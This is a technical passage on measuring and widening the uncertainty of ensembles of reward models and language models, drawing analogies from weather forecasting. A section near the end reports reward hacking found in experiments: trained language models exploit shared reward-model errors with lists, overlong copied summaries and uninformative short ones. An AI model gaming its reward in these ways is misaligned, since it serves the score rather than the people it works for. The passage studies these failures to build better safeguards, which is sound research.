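The whole test is worth running separately on familiar data, on shifted data, and on replies selected by optimising against the ensemble, because the ratio may be much lower on these optimised replies than on ordinary ones. If a tester pools the three sets, the familiar cases will usually outnumber the rest and hide the errors in the other two.

Gleave and Irving trained their models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on more of these comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles. The training data can also affect the results. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, repeats its tests after training on other preference datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 examples. It also checks the calibration of upper and lower bounds. The lower bound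 matters most for a pessimistic safeguard, because the danger is that the true reward falls below it.

To get increasingly optimised replies, the tester can raise n in best-of-n sampling or save the language model at intervals during reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt every 2,000 training steps and measured how closely pairs of reward models agreed on how to rank them. Adding human judgements at the same points would show whether the ensemble's spread grows as fast as its error as optimisation continues.

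Selection complicates this test. Even a reliable ensemble of five somewhat overestimates the replies it picks, because a high average partly reflects individual errors that happened to be positive. Leaving out one member shows how much overestimation to expect. The other four members pick the best of n replies, and then the fifth member and the human judges both score that choice relative to the same reference reply. In a reliable ensemble, the true score is statistically like another member's score, so these two scores should be equal on average. If the human score is lower, the members share an error that inflated their scores for the chosen replies.

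Reward models from other pretraining runs help locate the error, as they did for Eisenstein and colleagues. If these models score the selected replies lower than models from the selector's own pretraining run do, the error probably comes from the base model. If the human judges score the replies lower still, that suggests an error common to all the pretraining runs, perhaps because they used the same text or preference data.

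### Confidence intervals

Twenty replies to each of 1,000 prompts make 20,000 cases, but these are not independent. If squared errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 20,000 cases are equivalent to 20,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3,000, independent cases.

To allow for this, the tester draws 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the replies and labels for each, and recalculates the ratio. The tester repeats this about 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the ratios as a confidence interval. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues resampled whole passages of text in a similar way, because one of their tests had 92,160 predictions from only 96 texts. They also used the same resamples for models of different sizes, which makes comparisons between sizes more precise.

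These intervals treat the trained members as fixed, so they don't show how much the ratio would change with five new fine-tuning runs. Training a second ensemble would. Deciding in advance which failed runs to exclude also helps. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues removed members with unusually high loss from one model family, which noticeably changed how fast spread seemed to shrink with model size. A broken member adds disagreement that has little to do with uncertainty, but removing members after seeing the results can make an ensemble look narrower than it is.

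### Spread between token probabilities

A language model that writes text gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so there is no single number whose variance one can calculate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result so that it adds up to one. For n members, this geometric pooling gives token y the probability

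q(y) = [q₁(y) × q₂(y) × … × qₙ(y)]^(1/n) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. The geometric spread is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the pooled prediction, where loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. It equals −log Z.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two members give the first one probabilities of 90% and 50%. Geometric pooling gives it 75%, Z is 0.894, and the spread is 0.112 nats. The pooled prediction's loss is lower than the members' average loss by this amount, whichever token comes next. An ordinary average gives the first token 70%, and the reduction would be 0.043 nats if the first token came next and 0.294 if the second did. Like a variance, the geometric spread depends only on the members' predictions and is zero when they agree.

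The same calculation applies to reward models. The difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, so averaging score differences is geometric pooling with two possible outcomes. If one reward model scores reply A 2.2 points above reply B and another scores them equally, the average difference is 1.1 points, which corresponds to the same 75% probability, here that people prefer A.

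The more common measure is the mutual information between the next token and the choice of member, also called BALD. It is the entropy of the members' ordinary average minus the average of their entropies. In the example this is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats, close to the geometric spread. The two measures are nearly equal when the members differ only slightly. With mutual information, as with the variance split in the first section, ignorance that the members share can be counted as noise.

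Geometric spread leaves out shared ignorance too, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare it with a total that includes it:

visible share = spread / (average member loss − irreducible loss)

The irreducible loss is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. We also multiply the spread by n/(n − 1) to correct for the ensemble's size, n. For example, suppose two members have an average loss of 2.50 nats per token, their pooled prediction has a loss of 2.42, and the irreducible loss is 2.10. The spread is 2.50 − 2.42 = 0.08, which the correction doubles to 0.16. The average loss exceeds the irreducible loss by 0.40, so the visible share is 0.16/0.40, or 40%.

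### Why the benchmark is about one half

For squared error, a large reliable ensemble has a visible share of one half, because its shared and individual errors have the same variance. For any large ensemble, a visible share f gives a spread-error ratio of √(f/(1 − f)), so a share of 20% means a ratio of 0.5.

For log loss, the truth is the real probability distribution of the next token. When two distributions are close, the avoidable loss is approximately a weighted squared distance between them, so the visible share is again about one half. The share moves away from one half when the members differ more. Suppose the true probability of a token and each member's prediction are drawn independently, with equal chances of being 30% or 70%. The visible share of an infinitely large ensemble is then 51%. It is 58% if the two values are 10% and 90%, and 45% if they are 1% and 50%. A share of 45%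 is therefore not evidence that an ensemble understates its uncertainty, but a share of 15% probably is.

The weak point is the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly for natural text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by extrapolating the losses of five groups of models to unlimited size, and considered values from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte plausible. For three independently pretrained models with 9.7 billion parameters, the visible share is 9% if the irreducible loss is 0.260 and 14% if it is 0.334.

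The upper value is the lowest loss that any of their models achieved on the same text. No predictor can do better than the irreducible loss on average, so the irreducible loss should not exceed this value. Using this value in the formula therefore gives a ceiling for the visible share. If the ceiling is well below one half, the ensemble is too narrow, even though the exact irreducible loss is unknown. For a fine-tuned ensemble, the lowest loss has to be measured on the task's own text.

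A larger reference model can also be used in place of the truth to estimate the avoidable loss for each passage. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this too, and the visible share depended on their choice of reference. A reference that makes the same errors as the members makes the visible share too high, just as a related judge does for reward models. They also left out the largest models in one family, because it was less certain that the reference was better than those models.

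For reward models, the irreducible loss comes from disagreement between people, which can be measured by having several people label the same case. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels per case are enough for the squared-error version of this calculation, but the logarithmic version generally needs more, so squared error is more practical when labels are scarce.

### Common results and what to check next

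| Result | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio well below 1 on familiar data | Shared errors, bias, exaggerated scores or too little noise subtracted | Calculate the mean, variance and predictability biases, using repeated labels |
| Ratio near 1 on familiar data but low on optimised replies | Members extrapolate in the same wrong direction | Leave out one member and add scores from models with other bases |
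| Ratio near 1 with a model as judge but low with people | The judge shares the members' errors | Use a judge with a different base and different preference data |
| Ratio near 1 but error no larger where spread is larger | Spread does not follow error from case to case | Compare spread with reply length or one model's entropy as a predictor of error |
| Ratio well above 1 | Too much noise subtracted, a related judge or a failed member | Multiply errors from two independent labels, then drop each member in turn |
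| Visible share well below one half even at its ceiling | Errors that pooling cannot remove | Repeat the test with members from different bases |

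## What experiments on shared-base ensembles have found

Several experiments have shown that models fine-tuned from one base disagree less than separately pretrained models, a comparison that requires only the models' predictions. Fewer have directly tested whether the members of a shared-base ensemble disagree too little for the size of their errors, which also requires a stand-in for the truth. The smaller spread alone doesn't show that they do, because if separately pretrained models disagreed twice as much as their errors justified, a shared-base ensemble might have about the right spread.

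The best measurements so far suggest the opposite, because even separately pretrained language models disagree much less than they should.

### Separately pretrained models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much models disagree about the next token in 96 passages of web text from August 2026, which they chose to limit overlap with the models' training data. They made 72 comparisons between public models with up to 671 billion parameters. The cleanest evidence comes from three families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, whose developers pretrained the same model several times from different seeds. The team also trained its own family of small models that predict text one byte at a time.

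The table shows the smallest and largest ensembles in each public family. The previous section's formula gives the spread-error ratios from the visible shares, but it is only approximate for log loss.

| Family | Parameters per model | Spread, nats per byte | Visible share, at most | Spread-error ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.047 | 8.1% | 0.30 |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.030 | 11.7% | 0.36 |
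| DataDecide (C4 text) | 7 million | 0.038 | 5.3% | 0.24 |
| DataDecide (C4 text) | 1.3 billion | 0.021 | 11.8% | 0.37 |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.031 | 9.3% | 0.32 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 14.4% | 0.41 |

These figures are upper bounds because they assume the highest plausible irreducible loss. Even so, none of the ensembles has much more than two fifths of the spread needed to match its error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute much of the missing spread to limited model size. If no model of a given size can represent the true probabilities, every member errs in a similar way, whatever its seed.

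Spread also falls slowly as models grow. Within each family it is roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ ranges from 0.08 for the byte-level models to 0.20 for Delphi. A model ten times larger has 17–37% less spread. In the byte-level models, spread changed little with further training after an early stage.

### What a shared history costs

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much disagreement is lost when models share part of their training. They copied their byte-level models at four points during pretraining, trained each copy on the remaining data in a new order, and compared its predictions with those of the original run. Their measure of spread behaves like a variance, so the table also gives its square root, which is more relevant to a safeguard that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. The table's ranges cover models of different sizes.

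| Training in common | Spread, relative to independent seeds | As a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% | 95–102% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% | 91–99% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% | 81–85% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% | 50–62% |
| 62.5%, followed by LoRA training only | 9–18% | 30–42% |

They summarise the results for full training with a formula:

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (fraction of training in common)^0.445

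Models that share half of their training have about 63% less spread than models trained from independent seeds. For models that share 90%, the formula gives a loss of about 82%, but this is an extrapolation, since no copies tested shared more than 62.5%. The formula also leaves 14% of the spread when models share all their training, even though such models would be identical and could not disagree. The loss at 90% could therefore be larger than 82%.

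For the last row of the table, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the models that had completed 62.5% of their training and trained two LoRA adapters on each. The adapters had two to four times less spread than copies whose weights could all change. At rank 8, they kept only 10–12% of the independent-seed spread at every model size. In the larger models, raising the rank to half the model's width increased this to as much as 18%. The adapters also used a different optimiser, so their low rank may not be the only reason for the smaller spread. Greater accuracy does not explain their agreement, because pooling two adapters always gave a higher loss than continuing to train all the weights of a single model.

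If separately pretrained models have a visible share of 10%, their spread-error ratio is 0.33. LoRA members with the same average loss but only 10–18% as much spread would have a visible share of 1.0–1.8% and a ratio between 0.10 and 0.14. This estimate combines results from different models, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

Fine-tuning a reward model could restore some disagreement among ensemble members because it changes the task, adds a scoring layer with random starting values, and can give each member different data. The byte-level experiments kept the same task and data, used models with at most 170 million parameters, and had only one shared run at each size. Experiments on reward models are therefore needed to show whether the effect carries over.

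### The first warning from reward models

In 2022, Gleave and Irving were worried that ensembles fine-tuned from a shared base model might understate their uncertainty. They fine-tuned ensembles from base models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The pooled probabilities were well calibrated, both on Reddit posts like those in the training data and on news articles. Calibration improved with larger models and more training data.

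The members' disagreement was less useful. In one experiment, Gleave and Irving used an ensemble of 417-million-parameter models to choose 4,096 training comparisons from a pool of 92,858. For each choice, they drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one on which the members disagreed most. This strategy, called active learning, should find the comparisons that improve the model most. But the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better. In earlier work, a similar method had helped in about three quarters of a set of Atari games and simulated robotics tasks.

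The failure could have had other causes. For example, no selection rule could have beaten random choice if all the comparisons in the pool were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore used the synthetic data described earlier, for which an oracle model supplied the true probabilities. They ranked the comparisons by the variance between members and by the error of the pooled prediction. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, the highest value they found. Training each member on a different random half of the data made no significant difference.

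Gleave and Irving concluded that the uncertainty estimates were poor, since a correlation of 0.36 between spread and error explains only about 13% of the variation in error. But as with weather ensembles, even a perfectly reliable ensemble would have a modest correlation. If errors follow a bell curve and the spread varies between cases as much as it typically does in weather forecasts, the rank correlation for a large ensemble of this kind would be only about 0.30 to 0.45. They do not report how much their ensemble's spread varied, so 0.36 could be close to the highest attainable value or well below it.

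They also suggested, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might give adequate estimates. This seems optimistic. With three members, the estimated variance is very noisy, which lowers the correlation. With 42 members, the estimated standard deviation is typically within about 11% of its true value, so adding more members would reduce the noise only slightly.

A correlation can't show whether the spread was too small. Gleave and Irving also did not pretrain several base models for comparison, so their explanation that the shared base was the cause remained a conjecture.

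### Five bases compared with one

Eisenstein and colleagues tested that conjecture with their separately pretrained T5 language models, five at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging replies from an assistant, and checking whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with the article.

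On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models differed much more on replies selected for a high score. When two of the largest models each scored 64 summaries, they gave the top score to the same one 43% of the time if they shared a base and 26% if they did not. Training a language model against one of the reward models reduced agreement further, especially between reward models with different bases.

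These experiments also give some evidence about error. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to choose the best of many replies, then scored that reply with the others. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row. The last column, calculated from their results, is the drop in score under same-base models divided by the drop under different-base models.

| Task and model size | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same base | Score from models with other bases | Share of drop found with the same base |
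|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 36% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 48% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 59% |

This comparison resembles the leave-one-out test in the previous section, but uses models from other bases instead of human judges. In all six cases, those models scored the chosen replies lower than the shared-base models did. If the lower scores are closer to the truth, the shared-base models overrated the replies by more than their disagreement suggested. They may understate their uncertainty by even more than this comparison shows, because all the reward models learned from the same preference data and can share its errors.

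### How much the extra disagreement helped

Separate pretraining also led to better choices. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model to compare the best of 64 summaries with summaries from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size won 85.3% of the comparisons on average. Choosing with five models that shared a base raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different bases raised it to 90.0%. For the assistant, choosing the best of 32 replies, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

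When judged by PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, both kinds of ensemble also did better than a single reward model. Ensembles of separately pretrained models again did better than shared-base ensembles on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two on the assistant's replies. On this evidence, even a shared-base ensemble is worth having, but the gain from separate pretraining depends on the task.

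The ensemble win rates above come from plain averages of the members' scores. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gave a win rate of 89.5% for summaries with separately pretrained models, and using the lowest score gave 88.3%. These pessimistic methods did slightly better than averaging in the smallest models, but not in general. So most of the improvement came from averaging away individual errors rather than from acting on disagreement. This would be expected if the spread missed much of the error, although subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation might have worked better.

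Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. It includes a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the original, so reducing the penalty lets the language model search harder for high scores. With the smallest reward models, reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 produced summaries that the larger reward model rated much lower. The average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 after training against a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with a shared-base ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. The drop with separate pretraining was about a third as large as with a single reward model.

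Whether ensemble members shared a base made little difference on the factual-consistency task. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because very short summaries are an easy way to avoid factual errors, so every reward model gave them higher scores.

### Reward hacks that separate pretraining did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific bad behaviors that training had produced. They used ensembles of separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters, so the errors they found remained even without a shared base.

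After training against the ensemble, the assistant gave roughly half of its answers as lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Training against a single member had a similar effect for three of the five members. The other two encouraged lists less strongly, but the ensemble's average followed the majority.

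Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but training increased both far beyond anything in the preference data. Summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and every member of the factual-consistency ensemble rewarded these changes. Such summaries are less likely to contain factual errors, but they are also less useful.

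Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these habits to ensemble members that extrapolate in the same wrong direction once training moves replies far from the preference data. Even an ensemble built from several bases is therefore likely to fail to prevent some reward hacks.

### Whether larger models do better

Most of these models are small by current standards. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the problem probably shrinks as separately pretrained models get larger. When models become ten times larger, the part of the avoidable loss that pooling can't remove falls by about 32–53%, faster than the spread does, so the visible share grows in every family they fitted.

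Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the visible share is 13–20% for families whose models differ only in seed, and 33% for pairs that combine Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, which also differ in training data and methods. A 20% share would give a spread-error ratio of only 0.5.

The extrapolation is uncertain, partly because nobody knows the irreducible loss. For Delphi, plausible values of that loss give a share between 11% and 25% at a trillion parameters. If the irreducible loss were below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family, the share would fall with model size instead of growing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider values that low implausible.

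Other researchers have also seen disagreement shrink in larger models. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this a collapse of epistemic uncertainty and suggests that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. If each member averaged ten smaller models with independent errors, the variance between members would fall to a tenth, while any error common to all the smaller models would remain. But smaller disagreement isn't a fault if the error shrinks at least as quickly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that Kirsch did not account for how fast the shared error falls as models grow.

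Sharing a base also seems to do less harm in larger models. Among the byte-level models that shared 62.5% of their training, those with 2.7 million parameters kept 25% of the independent-seed spread, and those with 170 million kept 38%. In the reward-model experiments, models with the same base also detected a larger share of the drop in score as their size increased. Both trends were measured only in small models, and LoRA adapters of rank 8 did not show the same improvement.

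### Good calibration with very little disagreement

Several studies seem to contradict these results by reporting that ensembles built on one base work well. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) found good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification tasks. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that this paper compared its LoRA ensembles with models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained network, not with models pretrained separately. A LoRA ensemble can do well in that comparison even if its members disagree far less than those of an independent-seed ensemble.

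In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) let the members differ even less. A weight matrix can be written as a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value. All members share the directions from pretraining, and each learns its own strengths, small offsets and final layer. Apart from the final layers, this adds less than about 1% to the number of parameters.

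One experiment measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy when LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions. The gap was 13.4 percentage points for a single fine-tuned model, 9.9 for an ensemble of three separately fine-tuned models, 9.0 for five LoRA members and 3.8 for 16 members that differed in their singular values. Some of the singular-value ensemble's advantage came from having more members, since its gap was 5.8 points with four. It was also better calibrated than LoRA members or separately fine-tuned models when a smaller language model classified film reviews.

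These improvements are useful, but they concern the pooled prediction, not the spread. Turkoglu and colleagues showed with images that two ensembles can perform alike but have very different spreads. They trained ensembles to recognise the images in one data set, then added images from another to see whether disagreement would identify them as unfamiliar. The values below come from a single run, with disagreement measured as mutual information.

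| | Separately fine-tuned networks | Members with different singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar images | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| Average disagreement, familiar images | 0.110 | 0.007 |
| Average disagreement, unfamiliar images | 0.354 | 0.026 |
| Unfamiliar image has more disagreement than a familiar one | 82.5% of pairs | 82.7% of pairs |

The two ensembles were almost equally accurate and almost equally good at identifying unfamiliar images, but one had about 15 times as much disagreement as the other, or nearly four times as much when measured by standard deviation. It is therefore very unlikely that both ensembles' spreads match their errors. A human-review rule could work about equally well with either ensemble, but a penalty set as a multiple of the standard deviation would need a very different multiple for each.

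Developers can also change how much the members disagree by adjusting the size of the random differences between them at the start. In a flower-recognition task, increasing the initial variation in the singular values from 1% to 10% raised mutual information from 0.039 to 0.106 but lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 76.3%. With no initial variation, the members remained identical throughout training.

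### Disagreement as a guide to where the errors are

A review rule needs only the ranking of cases, so it could work even if the spread is far too small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well disagreement predicts differences in error across positions in a text, using a larger model's probabilities in place of the truth. They fitted a straight line from spread to error, which corrects the overall size of the spread, and measured how much of the variation in error the line explained on other passages.

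| Largest models tested | Explained by spread | Explained by one model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35% | 27% |
| DataDecide | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen pairs | 54% | 10% |
| Delphi | 35% | 12% |

Entropy, the uncertainty in a single model's prediction, can be measured without an ensemble. It was a worse guide than spread in all four of these families but a better one in the byte-level models at every size. The spread of separately pretrained models was also several times higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text. Their spread is therefore informative about difficulty, at least for errors the larger model doesn't share.

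The robot experiment by Khan and Šiljak gives a more mixed result for members that share frozen weights. Under normal conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error in the block's position was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, which is higher than Gleave and Irving's best result. Some of that correlation came from harder cases in which the block moved more, and it was 0.41 when the comparison held the block's movement fixed.

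It fell to 0.22 once the networks were predicting about 15 steps ahead from their own earlier predictions. Pooling predictions from all steps made disagreement look more useful than it was, because disagreement and error both grow with time. The step number alone ranked the errors just as well.

The networks' disagreement also grew less than their error when conditions became unfamiliar. Actions unlike those in the training data raised the error to 2.6 times its normal level by the tenth step, but raised disagreement to only 1.2 times. Khan and Šiljak then tested an alarm that went off when disagreement passed a threshold, which happened in 5% of normal runs. On the slippery floor, the networks' errors more than doubled, but the alarm went off in only 2% of runs.

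## Choosing what should differ between members

Adding members doesn't widen an ensemble, so to widen it developers have to change what differs between the members. Weather forecasters looked for differences that represented something uncertain and would still matter several days into the forecast.

### Small changes that will grow

Singular vectors are the small changes to the starting state that grow most over a chosen period, which is two days at the ECMWF. A small change evolves almost linearly for about that long, so a matrix M can describe what happens to it: a change x at the start becomes Mx two days later. The first singular vector is the x with the largest value of

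size of Mx / size of x

where size is a measure of energy that combines wind, temperature and air pressure. The second has the largest value among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

The search is worthwhile because most changes soon shrink. Suppose the starting state can change in 10,000 directions. Changes along 50 of them grow tenfold in two days, and changes along the rest shrink to a tenth of their size. A random change of size 1, spread evenly over all 10,000 directions, typically shrinks to about 0.7, while a change of size 1 that uses only the 50 growing directions grows to 10.

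M is far too large to store, but Leutbecher and Palmer explain how forecasters can find its singular vectors without doing so. One program steps a small change forward along an ordinary forecast. Another, called the adjoint, works backwards from the final difference to the parts of the starting state that affect it most. Alternating the two many times picks out the fastest-growing patterns. Forecasters multiply these patterns by random numbers, add them together, and choose the overall scale by experiment so that the ensemble has about the right spread.

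According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the centre still uses 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, and five for each of up to six tropical areas. It combines them with differences between 50 parallel estimates of the starting state, made by adding random errors to the observations. Experiments indicate that these estimates don't yet represent every source of error accurately. If they did, they would be enough on their own.

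The fastest-growing changes are a biased sample of the likely ones. Leutbecher and Palmer describe an idealised experiment with a perfect forecast model. Sampling the actual distribution of starting errors gave a more reliable ensemble than singular or bred vectors did, though the advantage was marginal by about day 5. Singular vectors are therefore most useful when forecasters don't know that distribution well.

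### Differences that have already grown

Forecasters can compute bred vectors without an adjoint model. They add a random change to a starting state and run the model with and without it for 6 to 24 hours. They scale the difference between the two runs back to the size of a typical analysis error, add it to the next analysis, and repeat. After several cycles, the random change becomes a pattern that recent weather has amplified.

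The errors that grew most in the past may not grow most in the future. Suppose an error has two parts, a and b, and in each cycle a becomes 0.8a + 2b while b becomes 0.5b. After repeated breeding, the error is almost entirely in a and shrinks by 20% per cycle. But an error in b alone roughly doubles in one cycle, and the first singular vector, which is mostly b, grows 2.2-fold. Real bred vectors do grow, because the weather keeps changing, but they can miss patterns that are about to grow faster.

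Palmer also objects that breeding shrinks the whole difference by one factor, whereas new observations correct large-scale errors much better than small-scale ones. He therefore prefers singular vectors in theory, but acknowledges that they may not be the reason the ECMWF's ensemble spreads more widely than its rivals'.

### Models that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere

For reward models, the counterpart of a singular vector is a change to the fine-tuned weights that barely affects scores on the preference data but greatly affects scores on new replies. Let w be a small change to the weights, Jw the resulting change in scores on the data, and Kw the change on new replies. The search would look for the w that maximises

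|Kw|² / (|Jw|² + ε|w|²)

where the small number ε prevents enormous changes to the weights. In practice, developers could train one member normally, then train another to fit the preference data equally well but score a set of unlabelled replies differently. Replies from best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning would be a sensible choice, because the safeguard has to judge replies like these.

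In the earlier example, every member learned a preference for length from replies of at most 300 words and extrapolated it to a reply of 1,300 words. The search could find a member that stops rewarding length after 300 words, fits the data equally well, and scores the long reply about 10 points lower.

However, the training data can't determine how far apart the members should be. In Young's linear example, the data did not constrain one weight at all, so any value fitted equally well. Forecasters can at least compare their perturbations with an estimate of the analysis error, but developers of reward models would need human judgements on some of the new replies to set the scale. The search could also produce members with absurd preferences, such as giving replies lower scores for containing semicolons, and a rule that uses the lowest score would then reject good replies. If the base model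 represents a correct and an incorrect dose of medicine almost identically, small changes to the weights are unlikely to make members disagree about the dose.

A team that regularly retrains its reward models could also try a form of breeding. It would take the difference between two members' weights after one round, scale it down, and add it to the starting weights for the next. This is more speculative, because fine-tuning has no proven counterpart to the growth of errors in the atmosphere.

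### Rewarding diversity during training

Two experiments used simpler ways to make members differ, but neither looked for disagreement on new inputs while keeping the fit to the training data fixed.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five LoRA adapters together and rewarded differences between their weights. They stacked one of the two thin matrices from each adapter into a tall matrix. With adapters of rank 8, the stack has only eight independent rows if the adapters are identical, but can have 40 if they differ. The number of independent rows is hard to optimise, so they used the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stack's singular values. They divided it by the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so that larger weights don't raise the score. For two single-row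 adapters of equal length, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), the results improved only slightly. Accuracy on preference data rose from 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble to 72.0%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49.6 to 48.5 percentage points. With a much smaller model, accuracy stayed at 69.7% and the gap grew by 0.1 points. These gaps are surprisingly large, since a model that is right 70% of the time could almost eliminate its gap by assigning 70% confidence to every answer.

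The result from reinforcement learning was more encouraging. The ordinary ensemble's spread rose quickly at first, which made it hard to tell good replies from those of an over-optimised language model. The diverse ensemble's spread rose more steadily as optimisation continued. Zhai and colleagues did not test whether either spread matched the error.

Different weights also don't guarantee different predictions. Five randomly initialised adapters of rank 8, with 4,096 columns each, start with a ratio within 1% of its maximum, which leaves little room to increase it. The preference term in the training loss depends only on the members' average score, so two members can drift in opposite directions without changing it. Their disagreement may then have little to do with what the data leave uncertain.

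Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded differences in predictions instead. They copied a small language model after 62.5% of its training and continued training both versions. The original learned as usual, while the copy also received a reward for disagreeing with the original about the next byte. The table gives results for a model with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte.

| Pair of models | Average loss | Spread | Loss after pooling |
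|---|---|---|---|
| Copies without the reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Half-strength reward | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Full-strength reward | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent seeds | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The full-strength reward increased the spread 2.7-fold but barely improved the pooled prediction, because the copy became less accurate. Across four model sizes, the higher average loss cancelled 93–106% of the added spread. The models trained from independent seeds had even more spread, and individually they were no less accurate.

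Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that this makes the reward pointless. That is right for anyone who wants better predictions, but the reward might still help a safeguard. The pooled loss hardly changed while the spread grew, so the ratio of spread to error must have risen. Random noise could also raise the ratio, so we need to know whether the members now disagree more where their pooled prediction is wrong, and average losses don't show that. The experiment also rewarded disagreement on training text, where the data already limit which predictions are reasonable.

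### Random factors in the weather model

Singular vectors and bred vectors only change the starting state. The ECMWF added stochastic physics to represent faults in the forecast model itself. At each step, the model uses approximate formulas to calculate how clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes change the temperature, wind and humidity. The scheme multiplies these changes by a random factor, originally between 0.5 and 1.5. If the formulas warm a region by 2 degrees a day, individual members might warm it by 1 to 3 degrees.

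The factor has to persist for a while to have much effect. Random factors in this range have a standard deviation of 0.29, but the average of 100 independent ones has a standard deviation of only 0.029. If each factor lasts for ten steps, the average over the same 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.09.

ECMWF reports that the original scheme increased the ensemble's spread and improved its probability forecasts. Palmer credits a later, more refined version of stochastic physics with improving scores in the tropics by about four days.

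Palmer and his colleague Martin Miller had rejected changing individual numbers inside the formulas. Palmer thought that this would still understate the uncertainty, because the formulas themselves were crude approximations. Miller worried that changing one process without the others would upset the balance between them. As late as 2018, Palmer wrote that no alternative had improved on the scheme's skill.

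In November 2024, however, the ECMWF switched to a scheme that perturbs quantities inside the formulas. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* that the old scheme did not conserve water properly. It changed the moisture in a column of air without a matching change in the rain reaching the ground, and in places the discrepancy was nearly as large as the rainfall. The new scheme perturbs 27 quantities, such as the rate at which cloud turns to rain, and then calculates everything else consistently. Each quantity has its own range of plausible values and its own random pattern, which varies gradually over days to weeks and over 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres.

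Outside the tropics, the new scheme reduced the spread above the surface by about 1–2% but increased the spread of near-surface wind by about 25% two days ahead. Forecasts of near-surface wind and temperature improved, while some forecasts of tropical winds became 1–2% worse. For an index of a large tropical weather pattern, the old scheme had produced too much spread. The new scheme produced less, and its spread matched the forecast error much more closely. Together with other changes, the new scheme allowed the ECMWF to make its singular-vector perturbations smaller.

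### Random factors in the base model

Each layer of a language model also adds a change to a state, which is a list of numbers for every token. Developers could therefore imitate stochastic physics by multiplying these changes by random factors that differ between members, then fine-tuning each member to fit the preference data again. Each member's factors should stay fixed, since ones that changed at every token would tend to average out over a long reply.

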